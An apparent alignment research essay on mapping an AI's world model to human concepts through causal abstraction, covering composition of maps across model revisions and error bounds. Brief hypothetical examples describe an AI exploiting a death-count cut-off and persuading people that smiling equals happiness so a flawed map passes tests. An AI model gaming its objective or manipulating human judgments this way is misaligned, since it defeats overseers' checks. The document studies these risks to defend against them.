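Some human concepts may have no state map. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* lists "civil war", "inflation", "being grateful" and "acting like an idiot", all of which can be causes or effects. The paper argues that people have never decided exactly how these words relate to microscopic descriptions of the world, so the missing map is not just a gap in our knowledge. If so, there is no correct map to find, yet every definition of abstraction considered here needs a state map before it can be applied.

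The paper suggests that a partial abstraction could be combined with some remaining vagueness, but does not develop the idea. One possibility is to use every map that competent speakers would accept. Suppose people agree that a conflict that kills 100 people is not a civil war and one that kills 10,000 is, but have no settled view on the numbers in between. An AI with a single cut-off at 1,000 deaths could keep a conflict at 999 deaths and count it as peace. If it used all the cut-offs from 100 to 10,000, it would find that this plan fails under most of those below 1,000, and could ask people about the outcome.

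Using many maps also shows when the answer to a causal question depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Suppose a conflict counts as a civil war once it reaches a certain number of deaths, and an AI's action raises the deaths from 900 to 1,100. The action caused a civil war only if the cut-off lies between 901 and 1,100. Under any other cut-off, there was either no civil war or one that would have happened anyway. The action causes 200 extra deaths wherever the cut-off is set, and most people would care more about those deaths than about whether the conflict counts as a civil war.

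## Carrying the map through revisions of the AI's model

An AI that keeps learning will replace its model of the world. Checking a state map against people's judgments takes a lot of work, so designers would like to reuse the old map after each revision. This is possible if the old model is a faithful summary of the new one. The three models then form a chain: the AI's new model, its old model and the person's model. If r is the state map from the new model to the old one (the revision map), the new state map translates in two steps:

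tau_new(v) = tau_old(r(v))

The pulled-back utility is U_new(v) = U_old(r(v)), so the AI needs only the revision map r and its old utility function to compute it. De Blanc's method needs the same two things, but its r gives probabilities for the old states instead of a single state. People who check plans in their own model also need the two routes to agree along the whole chain, and whether they do depends on the definition of causal abstraction.

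### Which definitions survive composition

Exact transformations compose, but the proof by Rubenstein and colleagues assumes that the old model is the same in both links, including its probabilities and its list of interventions.

Revisions often break this assumption. Suppose the old model and the person's model both put the share of happy people at 60%, and the AI then learns that it is 55%. The old model is no longer an exact transformation of the new one. Correcting the old model restores that link but breaks its link to the person's model until the person accepts the new figure. A map that designers have tested on a range of distributions, as in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, can tolerate some revisions. By that paper's measure, moving 5% of people from happy to unhappy is a distance of √0.05, or about 0.22, so a test with a radius of 0.25 would cover this revision.

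The lists have to match too. If the old model's link to the person's model covers only advertisements, but the revision map also covers conversations with individual voters, the chain covers only advertisements.

Uniform transformations compose without any condition on probabilities, as Beckers and Halpern prove. (Their theorem prints the two maps in the wrong order.) If c_r and c_old are the context maps of the two links, and omega_r and omega_old the intervention maps, then

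tau_old(r(M_new(u, i))) = tau_old(M_old(c_r(u), omega_r(i))) = M_human(c_old(c_r(u)), omega_old(omega_r(i)))

Composition also preserves mistakes. If the old map swapped "lit" and "dark" when both lamps were off, the new map does too, however good the revision map is.

Separate clusters also stay separate when the model is revised. Suppose the new election model replaces each vote with two variables, one for whether the voter turns out and one for which side they prefer. The cluster for the first group's total then grows from 33 variables to 66 and still shares none with the other groups' clusters. But separate clusters alone do not guarantee that the two routes agree.

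### An action that seems to do nothing

Strong abstraction does not always compose. The following counterexample uses Beckers and Halpern's definitions but does not appear in their paper. The new model contains two lamps, each on or off depending on the context. The old model contains only the number of lamps that are on, and the person's model contains only whether any lamp is on. The old model is a constructive abstraction of the new one, and the person's model is a constructive abstraction of the old one, so both abstractions are strong.

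The table compares two ways to translate actions. One goes through the old model, and the other derives the intervention map directly from the composed state map.

| Action in the new model | Translation into the old model | Person's model, through the old one | Person's model, derived directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn both lamps off | Set the number to 0 | No lamp on | No lamp on |
| Turn the first lamp on | None | None | Some lamp on |
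| Turn the first lamp off | None | None | Do nothing |

Turning off the first lamp rules out the number 2 but leaves 0 and 1 possible, and no intervention on the number matches that result. Both states in the person's model remain possible, so the direct calculation gives "do nothing", which is wrong if only the first lamp was on. The person's model is therefore not a strong abstraction of the new model or, by the same definition, a constructive one.

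Tau-abstractions compose if the lists match. When the revision map translates i as j, and the old map translates j as k, the composed state map translates i as k, because both calculations follow the same set of possible states. Turning off a single lamp causes no trouble, since that action cannot be on the first link's list. Strong abstraction fails to compose because it adds to the list every action that the composed map can translate.

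So designers should compose the intervention maps rather than derive a new one from the composed state map. In the lamp example, which has nine interventions counting "do nothing", the composed intervention map translates five, all correctly. The derived map translates all nine, two of them incorrectly. The drawback of composing is that "turn the first lamp on" has no translation, although "some lamp on" would be correct. Designers can check the four untranslated interventions one at a time by translating each one's outcome and comparing it with the person's prediction.

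The problem also disappears if the definition covers only interventions on whole clusters. Lorenz and Tull prove that downward and upward abstractions both compose, and their version of constructive abstraction is downward. Counterfactual abstraction is also downward, but it additionally requires the old model's probabilities to match in both links. Englberger and Dhami note that their abstractions compose too. According to Lorenz and Tull, these abstractions, after a necessary fix, correspond to mechanism-level abstractions, which match the models equation by equation.

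Lorenz and Tull also build a distributed abstraction as a chain, with an invertible re-description of the fine model followed by an ordinary abstraction. The re-description must keep inputs as inputs and must not create causal loops, even under the interventions on the list. If a network goes through many revisions, chaining creates a risk that they do not discuss. A chain of linear maps is still linear, but a chain of ten eight-layer alignment maps has 80 layers. Even if designers limit the complexity of each map, the composite could be flexible enough to perform the computation that they attribute to the AI.

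### How errors add up

Most revisions will match the old model only approximately, so designers need an error measure that stays under control along a chain. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, propose one. Each of their transformations assigns every variable of the finer model to a variable of the coarser one. It also gives a probability for each implementation of a coarse intervention. They measure the error as follows:

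1. Choose some coarse variables and the values to set them to.
2. Pick an implementation at random, run the finer model and translate the result.
3. Compare the distribution of translated results with the coarser model's prediction.
4. Repeat this for every choice in step 1 and take the largest difference.

The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. If a fair coin flip decides which of two distributions a sample comes from, the distance between them is the square root of the average information, in bits, that the sample gives about the result of the flip. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

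With this measure, the error of a chain is at most the sum of its links' errors. The proof uses the facts that the distance from one distribution to another is never more than the distance by way of a third, and that passing two distributions through the same map never moves them further apart.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to choose his maps, lacks the first property. Rischel and Weichwald give an example with two air conditioners and a temperature, each on a scale from 1 to 100. One simplification removes the second air conditioner's effect on the temperature, and another then removes the first one's. With both air conditioners set to 100, the divergences for the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, and the final model gives about 1% (the paper prints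 0.01%, but its equations give 1.2%). By the Jensen-Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the whole chain has an error of 0.37. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that, with Kullback-Leibler divergence, the error of a two-step chain can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each step is arbitrarily small.

The Jensen-Shannon distance also limits mistakes about value. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the distance is D, expected utilities differ by at most about 1.18D, by Pinsker's inequality. But small distances are hard to achieve. If one model gives a probability of one in a thousand to an outcome that the other rules out, the distance is already above 0.02.

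Measures based on a distance between states, such as those of Beckers and colleagues, need more care because a state map can stretch distances. A cut wire may be a small difference in the fine model but a large one in the person's model if it stops an ambulance from coming. Beckers and colleagues consider a revision that changes only the equations of the fine model. Suppose the person's model was an exact abstraction before the revision, and the revised predictions differ from the old ones by at most a. The error of the person's model can then reach k × a, where k is the most by which the state map stretches those differences.

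Over many revisions, stretching matters far more than the size of each error. Take a chain of ten maps, made up of the original map to the person's model and nine revision maps, each with an error of 0.02. If no map stretches distances, the total error is at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If each map can stretch them by a factor of 1.5, the limit becomes

0.02 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + ... + 1.5⁹) ≈ 2.27

The newest revision contributes the most, about 0.77, because its error passes through all nine other maps. With utilities between 0 and 1, the limit already guarantees nothing at nine maps, where it is 1.50 and so exceeds the largest possible error. Even the better figure of 0.2 is not very reassuring, because an AI that picks the best plan according to its model can still lose up to 0.4 in utility.

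Designers can prevent stretching by measuring the error of every link in pulled-back utility. The distance between two states of any model in the chain is then the difference between their utilities, which the maps to the person's model leave unchanged. But this measure gives no weight to anything the person does not yet value. If the person later comes to care about hens, the error limits do not show whether the chain has kept track of them.

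### Revisions that overturn the old model

After a scientific discovery, the new model should disagree with the old one, so a large error between them need not mean that the revision map is bad. Rischel and Weichwald point out that both models in a comparison are imperfect and that either may be closer to reality.

Sometimes the discovery affects only the causal theory, as when researchers found that LDL and HDL have opposite effects on heart disease. The person's concepts keep their meaning, so the composed state map still gives the right pulled-back utility even though the two routes disagree.

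The problem is worse if the old model treated two things as one. Suppose an AI's old medical model has a single variable for whether a patient's vital functions are working. That variable determines whether the patient has a pulse and whether they can regain consciousness. The person's model contains only "alive" and "can regain consciousness", and the old map determines "alive" from the vital-functions variable. The AI then learns about heart-lung machines, which supply the brain with blood while the heart is stopped for surgery.

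A revision map that copies pulse and consciousness can no longer make the old and new models agree, however it translates the vital functions. A patient on the machine has no pulse but can regain consciousness, and the old model never produces that combination without an intervention. If designers accept an approximate map that determines the vital functions from the heartbeat, the AI will count patients in the middle of heart surgery as dead.

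A direct map from the new model to the person's avoids this problem, because the old model was wrong in a way that the person's was not. The direct map can define "alive" by whether the brain has a blood supply, and the person's belief that living patients can regain consciousness then holds in every context of the new model.

A revision map could also leave some states untranslated. Zennaro notes that existing definitions require every fine-grained outcome to have a translation, and that dropping this requirement would probably mean rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the medical example, the map could cover only patients who are not on a machine, and the AI could ask people about the rest. This works well while machines are rare, but if the AI starts using them often, the map leaves out more and more of the cases that matter.

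### Composing or starting again

Even when a chain exists, designers can ignore it and fit a fresh map from the newest model to the person's. The strongest reason to do so is that a composed map can never use a distinction that the old model lacked. If r sends two new states to the same old state, the composed map must give them the same value. Suppose the old model represented smiles but not happiness, so the old map computed happiness from smiles. If the new model has a variable for each, a fresh map can use the happiness variable, but the composed map will still compute happiness from smiles alone, however much the AI's understanding of happiness improves.

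A fresh map also has the error of only one link. Suppose the newest model is within 0.05 of reality in Jensen-Shannon distance. By Rischel and Weichwald's reasoning, a direct map with an error of 0.1 puts the person's model within 0.15 of reality, while a chain with a total error of 0.2 guarantees only 0.25. They suggest a game for estimating a model's distance from reality. One player chooses an intervention, and a coin flip decides whether to carry it out in the world or simulate it in the model. The second player sees the result and estimates the probability that it was real. The better the model, the less the second player can gain over guessing. However, the game could not safely include a catastrophic action.

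The main argument against a fresh map is that designers have to solve the original problem again, and it gets harder as the AI's model gets finer. In Xia and Bareinboim's example with earthquakes, smoke and an alarm, 1,120 state maps match the person's probabilities if nobody intervenes. If a revision adds one variable, an irrelevant coin toss, the number rises to 10,090,080. A composed map avoids this search because the revision map turns whichever of the 1,120 maps people settled on into exactly one of the 10,090,080.

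Composing the maps also keeps the results of earlier checks. If people confirmed that the old map translates a situation correctly, and the revision map is correct for that situation, the composed map is correct too. Finding the revision map needs less human judgment than finding a map to the person's model, because it connects two models that the AI can run. This advantage is smaller if the AI writes the revision map and nobody else can check it, since an error there changes what the AI pursues, just as an error in the old map does.

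A sensible procedure is to make both the composed map and the fresh one and look at where they differ. In the smile example, they agree about everyone except unhappy people who smile and happy people who don't, so designers can show people those cases. If the fresh map disagrees with the composed one about ordinary, well-tested situations, it probably relies on a coincidence. The comparison will not reveal errors that both maps share, so people still need to check some cases where the maps agree.

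### When the person's model changes too

People also learn, and the effect on the chain depends on how their model changes. If a person simplifies their model, for example by replacing several diseases with "ill", designers can add another link at the end of the chain.

If the person learns finer distinctions, they must fit a new map from the AI's model to their new model. They can't get it by composing the maps they have, because one goes from the AI's model to their old model and the other goes from their new model to that same old model. The old map does help narrow the choice. Suppose the person in the earthquake example, who used to think only of "disasters", starts to distinguish earthquakes from smoke. With nobody intervening, 40,320 maps match the new probabilities, but only 36 of them also agree with the old map about which states are disasters and whether the alarm rings.

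The person's old utility function can serve as a starting point, because each state of their new model corresponds to a state of the old one. But it gives equal value to states that the person could not previously tell apart. Someone who has just learned about the hens that lay their breakfast eggs may not want to keep those values equal.

If the person gives up a belief altogether, such as a belief in ghosts, there may be no map between their old and new models. Designers then have to ask what the person values now, because a new map fitted to the old model would preserve a concern the person has abandoned.

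Always following the person's latest model is risky because an AI can influence what people believe. Suppose it persuades people that happiness is just smiling. They will then label everyone who wears the smile device as happy, and a new map that computes happiness from smiles will pass every test. Designers who kept the earlier map can see that an unhappy wearer's score has risen from 0 to 1. But labels can also change for good reasons. A doctor who learns about heart-lung machines will rightly start to count some patients without a pulse as alive. To tell the two cases apart, designers have to find out what changed people's minds, which they can't learn by comparing the models before and after.
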